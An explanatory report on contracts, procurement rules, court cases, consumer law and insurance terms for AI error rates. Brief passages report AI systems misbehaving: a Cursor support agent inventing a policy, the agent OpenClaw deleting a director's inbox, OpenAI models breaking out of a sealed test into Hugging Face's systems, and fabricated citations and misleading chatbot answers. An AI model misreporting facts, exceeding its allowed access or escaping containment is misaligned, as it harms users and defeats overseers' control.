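In an acceptance test, the supplier's agent works through cases the buyer has chosen, and the buyer can reject it if it makes too many mistakes. Under a service level, the supplier promises a certain performance each month or quarter after launch and returns part of the fee if the agent falls short. Audit rights let the buyer inspect logs or run its own tests instead of relying on the supplier's figures. A warranty of accuracy replaces the "as is" terms of a standard software licence and gives the buyer grounds to sue. Buyers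 can also ask for proof of insurance and for the right to end the contract with a refund if the errors continue.

A supplier may find it cheaper to pay small refunds than to meet its target. Suppose it charges $100,000 a quarter, must return 10% whenever it misses the target, and would have to spend $40,000 a quarter to meet it. It saves $30,000 a quarter by paying the refund and leaving the problem unfixed. The threat of termination is a stronger incentive, provided the buyer has another supplier available.

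### A clause with a number in it

Suppose a benefits agency wants an agent that wrongly refuses no more than 1% of eligible claims. Its contract might read:

> The agency will draw 300 eligible claims at random from last year's files without showing them to the supplier in advance. If the agent refuses more than three, the agency may withhold payment until the agent passes the test on a new sample. After two failures, the agency may terminate the contract and recover all fees.

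The test in this clause does not reliably separate agents that meet the limit from those that exceed it. An agent that refuses 2% of eligible claims, twice the limit, has about a 15% chance of passing the first test. Because the clause allows a second attempt, its chance of passing at least once is more than 25%. An agent that refuses only 0.5% has about a 7% chance of failing the first test through bad luck.

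A sample of 3,000 claims with a limit of 30 refusals would almost always separate the two agents. But experienced staff would have to work out the right answer for ten times as many claims, and their mistakes would end up in the answer key.

The choice of metric can matter more than sample size. The three agents in the table each handle the same 1,000 claims, 900 of which are eligible. Agent C escalates 200 claims to staff.

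| | Agent A | Agent B | Agent C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eligible claims refused | 27 | 5 | 6 |
| Ineligible claims paid | 3 | 35 | 2 |
| Claims escalated | 0 | 0 | 200 |
| Wrong decisions as a share of all claims (limit 3.5%) | 3.0% | **4.0%** | 0.8% |
| Share of eligible claims refused (limit 1%) | **3.0%** | 0.6% | 0.7% |
| Claims decided correctly without staff (minimum 95%) | 97.0% | 96.0% | **79.2%** |

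Each agent fails one test, shown in bold, and passes the other two. An agency that counts all errors alike would reject B, although B refuses the fewest eligible people. An agency that mainly wants to save staff time would reject C, which makes the fewest errors. A supplier that helps draft the contract will prefer a test that its own agent passes.

### Federal rules without a number

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees federal agencies for the president, has issued three memoranda on AI that apply to civilian purchases. The General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges contracts that many agencies buy through, has added a standard clause.

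OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), known as M-25-21, covers how agencies use AI, whether they bought it or built it. Its strictest rules apply to "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect interests such as people's rights, benefits, health or safety. Before using such a system, an agency must test it and write an assessment that compares its expected benefits with the existing process. Someone who didn't help develop the system must review the assessment, and an official must sign to accept the risk. The agency must then monitor the system and stop using it if it doesn't comply with the rules.

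The official who signs in effect accepts an error rate, though the memorandum does not require the official to write it down. An agency's chief AI officer can also waive a requirement that would increase overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations. Pilots of limited scale and duration are exempt.

The second memorandum, M-25-22, is OMB's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), which covers purchases. It requires agencies to test proposed systems before choosing one, to the greatest extent practicable. Contracts must let the agency evaluate the system regularly, for example every quarter. For independent evaluations, the agency must use its own data, which the vendor should not be able to see. A vendor that knew the test cases could tune its system to them. An agency that watches closely and gets detailed results may let the vendor do the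 testing instead.

The contract terms closest to a maximum error rate are optional. OMB encourages agencies to require vendors to correct unacceptable behaviour, meet performance standards before releasing a new version, and go back to the old version if the new one falls short.

OMB memorandum M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), applies to every large language model that agencies buy, however they use it. It implements an order by President Trump against "woke AI" and requires models to be truthful and politically neutral. Vendors must supply documents such as a model card, which describes the model and often gives its benchmark scores. Agencies can ask for more detailed accuracy results but don't have to. They can terminate the contract if a vendor refuses to correct a violation, which favours vendors that keep trying and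 failing over those that refuse. The memorandum expires in December 2027 unless OMB extends it. Hickok (2026) criticises it for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for its weak scrutiny of existing contracts.

GSA's AI contract clause took effect on 19 October 2026, ahead of formal rulemaking. It requires contractors to use "reasonable efforts" to make a model prioritise accuracy and admit uncertainty (Will, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, 2026). The June draft had required the model itself to be truthful (Crowell & Moring, *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback*, 2026). The final wording is closer to negligence than to strict liability, because a contractor whose model is often wrong can still comply if it has made reasonable efforts.

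The government's stronger protection is its right to test the model itself and suspend its use at any time. The June draft allowed unannounced tests with benchmarks the contractor had not seen (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026, *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*). The clause also overrides conflicting terms of service, as the law firm Wiley explains in *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*.

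For model updates, Zava (2026), in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*, describes a minimum of 30 days to test a major new version alongside the old one, and 15 days for a minor version. Contractors need only make reasonable efforts to provide this overlap. They must also report a change that materially worsens performance within seven days of identifying it, by which time the agent may have made many bad decisions. If another company controls the model, the contractor's main duty is to pass on that company's notice within five business days. For agents, the clause requires a summary of the intermediate actions the system recorded, which would help an agency find where an error began.

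| Rule | Applies to | Testing | If performance is poor |
|---|---|---|---|
| M-25-21 | AI that agencies use | Required for high-impact uses, before and after launch | Agency must stop high-impact uses that don't comply |
| M-25-22 | AI that agencies buy | Required before award where practicable; contract must allow regular evaluation | Depends on the contract |
| M-26-04 | LLMs that agencies buy | Not required | Agency can terminate if the vendor refuses to correct a violation |
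| GSA clause | LLM products in contracts with the clause | Government may run its own tests | Government may suspend use |

None of the four sets a numerical limit on errors. The European Union's AI Act doesn't either, but it goes slightly further by requiring makers of high-risk systems, which include many that assess claims for public benefits, to state each system's accuracy and the metrics used to measure it in the instructions. A public buyer can then compare suppliers and write the winner's figure into the contract.

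### Deloitte's refund in Australia

The American rules mainly cover AI that the government knows it is buying. Australia's employment department did not know it was buying AI work when it hired the consultancy Deloitte for about A$440,000 to review the computer system that penalises jobseekers who miss their obligations. The department published the report in July 2025. Christopher Rudge, a legal academic at the University of Sydney, noticed that it cited a nonexistent book and attributed it to one of his colleagues. He found about 20 errors, including an invented quotation from a court judgment, and alerted the press.

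In October the department published a corrected version, with a disclosure that Deloitte had used OpenAI's GPT-4o on the department's cloud account, under the department's licence. The reference count fell from 141 to 127. The department said the findings and recommendations were unaffected. Rudge was less sure, because some fake references had each been replaced with several real ones, which suggested that the original claims had not come from any particular source.

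Deloitte agreed to repay the last instalment of the contract price, about A$98,000 or 22% of the total. The payment schedule therefore determined the size of the refund, regardless of how many references were false or how much harm they could have done.

A simple acceptance test, looking up each reference, would have found the false ones before publication. At ten minutes each, checking all 141 would have taken about 24 hours and, at A$150 an hour, cost about A$3,500, less than 1% of the price. The test would not have shown whether Deloitte's conclusions were right, which is harder to check and matters more to jobseekers.

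Afterwards the department signalled that future consultancy contracts could include stricter terms on AI. Australia's Digital Transformation Agency already offered model clauses for agencies to control how suppliers use AI. Disclosing AI use helps a buyer decide what to check, but it doesn't make a report more accurate. A term requiring every reference to be genuine, with a refund for each one that isn't, would work no matter how the supplier wrote the report.

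American rules might not have caught the problem either. M-25-22 doesn't cover AI that a contractor chooses to use incidentally, though it tells agencies to consider whether to require disclosure. The GSA clause generally excludes AI that contractors use only internally. An agency would have to rely on the ordinary quality terms of its consultancy contract, as the Australian department did.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

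Buyers usually ask for fewer errors than the supplier wants to promise. But in a 2026 dispute with the Pentagon, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wanted to rule out a military use because it thought its product made too many mistakes.

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. The company did not want Claude to run fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human, or to carry out mass surveillance of Americans. In a statement on 26 February 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that current frontier models were not reliable enough to run such weapons and would put soldiers and civilians at risk. He accepted that the weapons might one day be important for national defence, and said Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon to make the technology more reliable. The objection to surveillance was about civil liberties,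 so better accuracy would not have removed it.

The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes. In a strategy memorandum that January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had directed officials to put "any lawful use" language in the department's AI contracts. A Pentagon spokesman said the department did not want weapons that operate without human involvement but would not let a company dictate how it made operational decisions. Government lawyers later argued in court that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation if it believed the Pentagon had crossed one of the company's limits.

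The Pentagon already had its own policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09. It requires realistic testing, and designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. It doesn't set a maximum error rate or ban fully autonomous weapons. The requirements in the OMB memoranda don't cover these weapons either, because they exclude national security systems.

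Each side had a reasonable claim to make the decision. Anthropic probably knew more about how Claude fails, while the Pentagon knew more about how it would use Claude and would have to answer for the results. But neither published an acceptable error rate for the task, or a test that could show whether a model was good enough. Anthropic's limit was also hard for a military buyer to plan around, because Anthropic gave no standard that a future model could meet to have the restriction lifted.

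#### The legal steps

On 27 February, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that the Pentagon would designate the company a supply chain risk. The Pentagon relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts in March. A federal judge in San Francisco temporarily blocked some of the government's measures that month. In August, a judge there found one of the designations unlawful, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026).

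Anthropic lost the other case on 25 September. In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit upheld the Pentagon's decision to exclude Claude under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that the department had sufficient grounds to consider continued use of Claude in its systems a national security risk. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. The ruling supports restrictions on the military's use of Claude and on defence contractors' use of it in Pentagon work. Anthropic said it disagreed and was considering further review.

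The court decided the case on the Pentagon's power to exclude a supplier, so it did not settle whether Claude was reliable enough for autonomous weapons. The industry association CCIA argues in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling widens what counts as a supply chain risk and leaves contractors less certain of their position. A company that believes its product is too unreliable for some task now has a commercial reason not to insist that the contract ban that use. The Pentagon could have avoided this by declining to renew the contract, and it would still have been free to choose other suppliers.

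OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of Hegseth's announcement. It said the agreement protected similar limits, partly by referring to existing law and policy. When a competitor is ready to take over the work, a supplier that insists on a stricter limit may lose the contract without changing what the buyer does.

GSA moved towards the Pentagon's position and then partly back. Its first draft clause would have let the government use a contractor's AI for "any lawful Government purpose". According to Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026), that draft came just after the government's "very public breakup with Anthropic". After industry objections, the June draft limited use to the purposes in the contract, as Crowell & Moring explain.

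### When a government's terms reach other buyers

Government purchasing has changed wider markets before. In 1993 President Clinton ordered agencies to buy computers that met the Energy Star standard, which then generally meant using no more than 30 watts when idle. Manufacturers built the low-power idle mode into the machines they sold to everyone, because adding it was cheap and easier than making a separate version for the government. The standard was easy to check with a power meter, and many companies could meet it.

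AI developers also sell much the same models to governments and private companies, so an improvement made for one large buyer can reach the others. Error rates are harder to copy from one contract to another than a limit on watts, because they depend on the task and on how the deployer sets up the agent. A bank deciding how many mistaken payments to accept would learn little from a 1% limit on wrongly refused benefit claims. Testing rights are easier to reuse. Zava advises private buyers to copy the structure of GSA's evaluation window and production tests, but not to assume they have GSA's bargaining power.

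Even GSA's power has limits. Suppliers objected to its drafts, and the final clause requires reasonable efforts where the June draft had required truthful models. When only a few companies make the strongest models, an agency that insists on a strict error limit may get no bids. OMB also acknowledges that when an agency buys through a reseller, what it can learn about a model depends on how willing the developer is to cooperate.

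Testing rights are useless to an agency that can't design a test. To design one, it needs people who understand the task and the statistics, and cases with known answers that the supplier hasn't seen. Without these, the agency will probably rely on the supplier's benchmark scores, which may come from easier cases or count a different kind of error. Agencies could share tests for common tasks, but a shared test would become less useful as more suppliers saw it.

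Awarding contracts on price can turn a maximum error rate into a target. Under a federal method called "lowest price technically acceptable", the cheapest bid that meets the minimum requirements wins, and a bidder gets no credit for exceeding them. Suppose two agents meet the 1% limit on wrongly refused claims. One refuses 0.9% of eligible claims and costs $900,000 a year, while the other refuses 0.1% and costs $1 million. The agency would have to buy the first, even though, with 200,000 eligible claims a year, the second would prevent 1,600 wrongful refusals for an extra $100,000, or $62.50 each.

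## Customer-service chatbots and AI search answers

A government can write an error limit into its contract, but someone who asks an airline's chatbot about fares or reads an AI answer in Google search gets whatever accuracy the company provides. Consumers can sue, complain or go elsewhere only after they notice an error, and most errors do too little harm to be worth pursuing.

### Moffatt v. Air Canada

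Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. That day, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked its chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. The chatbot replied that someone who had already travelled could claim the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. But the reply linked to a page stating that the airline would not consider requests made after the trip. Moffatt bought two one-way tickets for C$1,630.36 and applied for a partial refund, which Air Canada refused. One of its representatives admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

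In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, the airline argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" because it in effect treated the chatbot as a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal held Air Canada responsible for everything on its website, including the chatbot. The airline also argued that Moffatt, the customer, could have found the right rule on a page the chatbot linked to, but the tribunal saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of a website against another.

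Moffatt won on negligent misrepresentation, a tort that allows some claims for purely financial loss. The claimant must show that the company owed them a duty of care and negligently made an untrue or misleading statement, and that they reasonably relied on it and lost money as a result. The tribunal awarded C$650.88 for the difference in fares, C$36.14 in interest and C$125 in tribunal fees, a total of C$812.02.

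Nobody in the case asked how often Air Canada's chatbot was wrong. The airline gave the tribunal no information about the nature of the chatbot, and the tribunal found the airline careless on the basis of one wrong answer. A company that had tested its chatbot on thousands of fare questions might have had a defence, since the duty is only to take reasonable care. Air Canada also relied on its contract with passengers but didn't produce the relevant terms, so a company that did produce them might win on that point. The ruling doesn't bind other courts, and Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, a note to other legal scholars, called it a "low-level decision" with a rather superficial analysis.

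### Why a small award deters little

Suppose a chatbot gives the same wrong advice to 1,000 passengers a year and each overpays by C$650, for a total loss of C$650,000. If ten of them go to a tribunal and win C$812 each, the airline pays C$8,120, just over 1% of what passengers lost. Spending C$50,000 on checks that prevented every one of these errors would save the airline money only if at least 62 passengers would otherwise have won such claims. The airline also keeps the overpayments of everyone who doesn't sue, so it has even less reason to pay for the checks. It might lose money on the error only if enough angry customers switched to other airlines.

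Few people would sue. Moffatt waited 15 months from the first refund request to the decision and recovered less than the flights cost.

A class action can change the calculation by combining all 1,000 claims into one suit for C$650,000. *Consumers and Class Actions* (2019), a US Federal Trade Commission study, found that in the median settlement that required people to file a claim, only 9% of those notified did so. A company that settles by paying a fixed sum into a fund pays the same amount however few people claim. But many American consumer contracts require each customer to go to arbitration alone. The US Supreme Court upheld such a clause in *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion* (2011), a dispute over $30.22 in sales tax on a phone advertised as free. Chatbot errors are also hard to combine into a class action because each customer has a different conversation and may not have relied on the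 answer.

Chargebacks, in which a customer asks the card issuer to reverse a payment, are much less work than a lawsuit. The merchant loses the sale and usually pays a fee, and card networks can penalise merchants with too many disputes. Chargebacks work best when the customer received nothing or something quite different from what the seller described. A passenger who took the flight and disputes only the fare has a weaker case.

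A regulator can act for all customers without waiting for each one to complain. Since April 2025, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority has been able to fine companies that break consumer law up to 10% of their worldwide turnover without first going to court. Paying for the C$50,000 checks can be cheaper than risking a fine that size, even if the regulator rarely imposes one.

### Wrong answers in Google search

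Google's Gemini models write AI Overviews, short answers that appear with the ordinary search results. Oumi, a start-up that sells tools for building AI models, measured the overviews' accuracy for The New York Times. It used SimpleQA, OpenAI's set of 4,326 difficult factual questions with known answers. Oumi's software entered each question into Google and captured the overview and the passages it cited. One AI model compared the overview with the answer key, and another checked whether the cited passages supported each sentence in the overview.

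The Decoder reports that Google's AI Overviews were right 85% of the time in October 2025, when they ran on Gemini 2, and 91% in February 2026, after the move to Gemini 3. But the share of correct answers that readers could not verify from the linked sources rose from 37% to 56% over the same period. With Gemini 3, 39% of overviews were both correct and fully supported by their sources.

Google says the study has "serious holes" because SimpleQA doesn't resemble what people actually search for and has errors in its answer key. It prefers its own corrected version, which has about a quarter as many questions. Oumi replies that Gemini models score within about three percentage points on the two versions. Google's objection that SimpleQA doesn't resemble real searches is stronger, because many searches are easier than SimpleQA's questions, and many have no single right answer. Oumi also scored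 only the overviews whose citations it could trace to particular passages, and people checked only a small sample of the AI judges' decisions. On the other hand, an overview counted as correct if it answered the question, even if it added something false. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* points out that Oumi didn't test whether people would have found better answers in ordinary search results, so the 9% error rate has no baseline.

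Google handles about five trillion searches a year. TechSpot reports more than 57 million wrong answers an hour, the result if every search shows an AI overview and one in ten overviews is wrong. *Google’s AI Overviews Produce Hundreds of Millions of Inaccurate Answers Every Day* (Chandler, 2026) gives a maximum of 225 billion wrong answers a year, which would fit overviews on half of all searches. The Pew Research Center tracked the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025 and found AI summaries on 18% of their Google searches. The table applies Oumi's 9% error rate to each of these shares.

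| Searches with an overview | Wrong answers a year | Wrong answers an hour |
|---|---|---|
| All | 450 billion | 51 million |
| Half | 225 billion | 26 million |
| 18% | 81 billion | 9 million |

None of these totals is reliable, because Overviews have probably become more common since Pew's study and the error rate on everyday searches may be well below 9%. *Why Google AI Overviews expose AI's biggest problem* (2026) also cautions that the hourly figures are hard to estimate. But even the lowest row shows why individual lawsuits would have little effect. If the average wrong answer cost its reader one cent, readers would lose $810 million a year in total, but almost nobody would have a claim worth filing.

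Google search is free, so its users can't ask for a refund. They also may never notice an error, because a wrong date or dosage looks just like a correct one. Moffatt, by contrast, discovered the chatbot's mistake when the airline refused to pay.

### Wolf River Electric and other defamation suits

A person or company falsely described by an AI answer can have a much stronger legal claim than the person who reads it. In late 2024, sales staff at Wolf River Electric, a solar contractor in Minnesota, noticed that customers were cancelling contracts. The government had never sued the company, but former customers said they had read in Google search results that it had settled a suit by the state's attorney general over deceptive sales practices, according to PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI-generated claims*.

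Wolf River sued Google for defamation in March 2025. Its complaint alleges that Google cited numerous sources for the statements, none of which supported them. It also describes a customer who cancelled a $150,000 contract that month, even after Wolf River's chief executive explained that the statements were false. The company put its losses for 2024 at $24.7 million and later estimated its total damages at $110 million to $210 million.

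The Volokh Conspiracy's *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026) considers the case much stronger than earlier ones of its kind, because Wolf River appears to be a private figure with evidence of lost business. Public figures suing for libel in the United States must prove that the defendant knew a statement was false or recklessly ignored that possibility, but private figures generally have to prove only negligence. A jury might therefore have to decide how much checking a company must do before its AI accuses a business of fraud.

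In the latest reported ruling, on 9 January 2026, Judge Jeffrey Bryan sent the case from federal court back to Minnesota's state court because Google had missed a 30-day deadline for moving it. He didn't consider whether Google had defamed Wolf River.

Two judges have let other claims against Google proceed, though neither has found the company liable. In July, a Delaware Superior Court judge refused to dismiss Robert Starbuck's suit (*Starbuck v. Google LLC*, 2026). In September, a federal judge in Illinois let part of James Keene's suit proceed. Keene alleges that AI Overviews described him as serving a life sentence for murdering three women. Bot Mutiny's *Keene v. Google* (2026) reports that his amended complaint accuses Google of publishing false claims about him long after he had told the company they were wrong.

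A court in Munich went further, holding Google responsible for false statements in its AI search overview and ordering it to remove them or pay a fine. When people searched for either of two German publishers along with the word "scam", the overview answered that the company was known for dubious business practices. *Google Found Responsible for AI-Generated Search Results* explains that the overview had confused the publishers with other companies. Search engines usually have some protection because they only link to what others have written, but here the false connection appeared only in Google's summary. Google had not corrected the text after the publishers sent it a formal demand (ASIS, 2026). *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* (So, 2026) reports that Google is contesting the decision. *Accurate Facts Can Still Produce A False AI Answer* (Forrester, 2026) counts two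 German courts that now treat AI answers as the platform's own speech.

If more courts agree, Google will have a strong reason to reduce false accusations against named people and businesses, because a single error can lead to a claim for millions. It will have much less reason to reduce errors about medicines or tax deadlines, because the readers they harm rarely sue. The overall error rate could stay the same while the mix of errors changes.

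### What people say about errors

Unreliability was the most common concern in Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*. Over one week in December 2025, a version of Claude interviewed 80,508 Claude users in 159 countries about their hopes and worries for AI. Other Claude-based tools sorted the answers. Hallucinations, inaccuracy, fake citations and the work of checking came up in 26.7% of interviews, ahead of jobs and the economy (22.3%) and loss of human autonomy (21.9%). Of those interviewed, 81% said AI had taken a step towards what they wanted from it.

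About 21,500 people therefore named unreliability as a concern while still using AI. The study can't show what error rate would make them stop, and the sample was unlikely to include people who had already quit using AI because of its mistakes. People who distrust AI may also have been less willing to let an AI interview them.

People outside that group sound less tolerant. In a survey of 5,728 customers by the research firm Gartner, published in 2024, 64% said they would rather companies did not use AI in customer service, and 53% said they would consider switching to a competitor over it. Like the demands people make of driverless cars, these answers commit them to nothing, while switching takes time and may mean paying more.

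### Algorithm aversion

In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), the psychologists Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey tested more directly how people react when a machine makes mistakes. They asked people to make forecasts, such as how well business students would do based on their applications. Some participants first saw a statistical model's forecasts and how they turned out. All participants then chose whether their pay would depend on the model's next forecasts or a human's. Those who had seen the model's results were less likely to choose it, even when they had seen it beat the human. They lost confidence in the model faster than in a person who made the same mistake.

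Later experiments qualify this result. In 2018 the same researchers found that people were much more willing to use an imperfect model if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly. In *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019), Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore found that people gave the same advice more weight when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than from other people. The preference weakened when people had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own, and experts relied on the algorithm less than laypeople did.

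The two sets of results can be reconciled because Logg's participants generally had not watched the algorithm fail, while Dietvorst's became averse after they had. Aversion seems to depend on the errors people see. If a search engine gets 9% of answers wrong and a reader notices one error in ten, the reader sees an error rate of about 0.9% and may consider the product excellent. A developer could therefore improve its reputation by making errors less noticeable without reducing their number. These experiments used numerical forecasts, though, and people may react differently to a chatbot that apologises and tries again.

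### What people do about errors

Few people check the sources behind AI search answers. In Pew's browsing data from 2025, users clicked a source link inside the summary on 1% of search pages with an AI summary. They clicked an ordinary result on 8% of those pages, compared with 15% of pages without a summary. They stopped browsing altogether on 26% of pages with a summary and 16% of those without.

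In a Pew survey of Americans who had seen AI search summaries, only 6% said they trusted the summaries a lot, and nearly half had little or no trust in them. Yet people rarely open the sources. This can be reasonable, since confirming an actor's age isn't worth 30 seconds, and readers may check more when the answer matters. Click data also doesn't capture people who compare the summary with the snippets below it.

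In a 2025 survey of 48,000 people in 47 countries by the University of Melbourne and KPMG, 66% of employees who used AI said they had relied on its output without evaluating its accuracy, and 56% said they had made mistakes at work because of it, though they kept using it.

Customers do leave when an error is obvious and annoying and they can easily switch to another product. In April 2025, users of the programming tool Cursor found that it logged them out when they switched computers. An AI support agent told one of them that this was a new policy, but no such policy existed. The story spread on programmers' forums, and some users said they were cancelling their subscriptions. A co-founder apologised, refunded the user who had reported the problem and said the company would label AI replies to support emails. The backlash did more to change the company's conduct than damages of C$812 would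 have, but Cursor's customers were programmers who could compare notes and move to a rival within minutes, and it is harder for a bank's customers to switch.

### Companies that pulled back, and one that didn't

McDonald's tested AI order-taking with IBM at more than 100 drive-throughs and ended the trial in 2024. In 2021, its chief executive had said an early version was about 85% accurate and needed staff help on about one order in five. Customers posted videos of orders going wrong. A wrong order is a small loss, but the customer notices it within minutes and the restaurant has to replace it, so McDonald's, unlike Google, bears much of the cost of its errors.

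Commonwealth Bank of Australia cut 45 customer-service jobs in 2025 after introducing a voice bot that it said had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. The workers' union said calls were increasing. The bank reversed the cuts that August and apologised, admitting that it had not properly assessed whether it still needed the workers.

In February 2024 the payments company Klarna announced that its AI agent had handled 2.3 million conversations in its first month, two-thirds of the company's customer-service chats. Klarna said that customers were as satisfied with the agent as with human staff, and that repeat inquiries had fallen by 25%. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said that the focus on cost had lowered quality, and Klarna began recruiting people again so that customers could always reach a person. It kept the agent, which continued to handle most of the work. By late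 2025 Klarna said that the agent was doing the work of 853 full-time staff and had saved the company $60 million.

All of these results come from Klarna, which was promoting itself as an AI company before its stock-market listing. None of them is an error rate, because a satisfied customer may have received a wrong answer and a customer who didn't ask again may have given up. But Klarna's approach makes sense where errors are easy to correct, because a deployer can tolerate a higher error rate if customers can easily reach a person who can fix them.

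### How far the FTC can reach

American consumer-protection law prohibits deceptive and unfair business practices, for free products as well as paid ones. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decisions. Companies must also have a reasonable basis for factual claims before making them.

The FTC accused Workado of advertising a tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate when independent testing put it at 53% on general text. In a 2025 settlement, Workado agreed not to make such claims without reliable evidence. The FTC brought a similar case against DoNotPay, the "robot lawyer" company, as part of Operation AI Comply. PPC Land's *FTC orders seven AI chatbot companies to detail child safety measures* describes this 2024 campaign as targeting deceptive uses of AI. Neither settlement set a minimum accuracy, so Workado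 could have legally sold the same detector by advertising it as 53% accurate.

The FTC has also been investigating since 2023 whether OpenAI's ChatGPT violates consumer-protection law, according to Claims Journal (2025). FKKS's *FTC Investigates Possible ChatGPT Harms* reports that the agency demanded documents on OpenAI's public statements about its products' accuracy, its disclosures of their limitations and any research into what consumers understood. That research matters because a disclaimer such as Google's "AI responses may include mistakes" may not be enough if a company's other marketing leads people to expect reliable answers.

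On 14 October 2026 the FTC sent new subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI, as Curi (2026) first reported in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*. Each is more than 50 pages long and asks about security incidents, safeguards, privacy policies and marketing, according to Bot Mutiny's *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026). Axios reported later that month that the agency had also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. A subpoena demands evidence but doesn't accuse a company of breaking the law. The investigation is mainly about safety incidents, but the marketing material could let the FTC compare what the companies told customers about reliability with the results of their own tests.

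The FTC can also call a practice unfair, even if the company never misled anyone. It must show that the practice causes substantial injury, that consumers can't reasonably avoid the injury, and that benefits to consumers or competition don't outweigh it. A small harm to a great many people can count as substantial, so the rule covers losses that private lawsuits miss. The agency would find it harder to show that the benefits don't outweigh the harm. In the example of 81 billion wrong answers that cost a cent each, there would also be about 819 billion right ones. If each of those saved its reader a cent's worth of time, the benefits would be about ten times the harm. The FTC would have a better case against a specific failure that a company knew about and could have fixed cheaply, such as leaving up a false answer about a drug after doctors had reported it.

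Even if the FTC wins a case, consumers might not get refunds. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the Supreme Court took away the agency's main route to court-ordered repayment, and the remaining routes are slower and narrower. Individuals can't sue under the federal law, though most states have similar laws that let them. The deception rules also give companies a reason to say little about accuracy, because a developer that advertises a 2% error rate has to be able to prove it, while one that only warns of possible mistakes gives the FTC no figure to test.

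## Insurers' exclusions for AI

An insurer needs an estimate of how often an AI agent is wrong before it can sell cover for the agent's errors, even though a company can avoid giving its customers that figure. The insurer can then charge more for an unreliable agent, require safeguards as a condition of cover, or refuse to cover the agent, which dozens of American insurers sought permission to do in 2026.

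### What an insurer needs to know

The premium for insuring an agent covers the claims the insurer expects to pay, plus a margin for costs and profit. A safeguard that prevents some of the agent's errors reduces those claims. If the insurer lowers the premium accordingly, the deployer has a reason to buy any safeguard that costs less than the reduction.

An insurer can do this only if it knows how often losses occur, how large they are and what its customers do to prevent them. If half of its customers have expected claims of $20,000 a year and the other half $80,000, an insurer that can't tell them apart must charge everyone at least $50,000, which is a bad deal for the safer customers. As they leave, the premium rises towards $80,000. Economists call this adverse selection. Insurers also worry about moral hazard, which is when customers take less care because they are insured. Most losses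 must also be independent, so that each year the many customers without a loss pay for the few who have one.

It can be hard to work out exactly what an agent did and why, because agents leave little record of their actions and can behave differently when they repeat a task. Li's *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents* describes one such case, in which OpenClaw, an open-source agent, deleted the inbox of a director at Meta.

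The broker Gallagher found that AI-related lawsuits grew by 978% between 2021 and 2025, according to Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026). Most of these suits have concerned matters such as intellectual property, privacy and discrimination, so their number is a poor measure of how often agents make mistakes.

### Three standard exclusions

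Most business insurance policies don't mention AI. Such a policy may still pay for an AI loss because nothing in it excludes one, which insurers call "silent" cover. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a paper from a Washington think tank, shows how unreliable silent cover can be. In July 2026, OpenAI models meant to be in a sealed test broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. Security officers then advised companies to check how their policies define a "user". If the definition includes only employees and contractors, the policy may not pay for what a rogue agent does.

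The Insurance Services Office (ISO), part of the data company Verisk, writes standard wording that many American insurers use. It published its exclusions for generative AI in July 2025, and insurers could start using them in January 2026. Insurers can choose to add them to commercial general liability policies, which cover businesses against claims for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury" such as defamation.

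| Form | Cover it removes | A claim the insurer could refuse |
|---|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | All three kinds of injury and damage | A restaurant's chatbot tells a customer with an allergy that a dish contains no nuts |
| CG 40 48 | Personal and advertising injury only | A chatbot falsely accuses a competitor of fraud |
| CG 35 08 | Bodily injury and property damage from products and completed work | A balcony collapses because a builder's AI miscalculated the load |

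In *Exclusion* (2025), the text of CG 35 08, the Insurance Services Office defines generative AI as any system that learns from data and has "the ability to create content or responses". This definition could include software that few people would call generative. The eye-screening software IDx-DR, for instance, arguably creates a response when it tells clinic staff to refer a patient.

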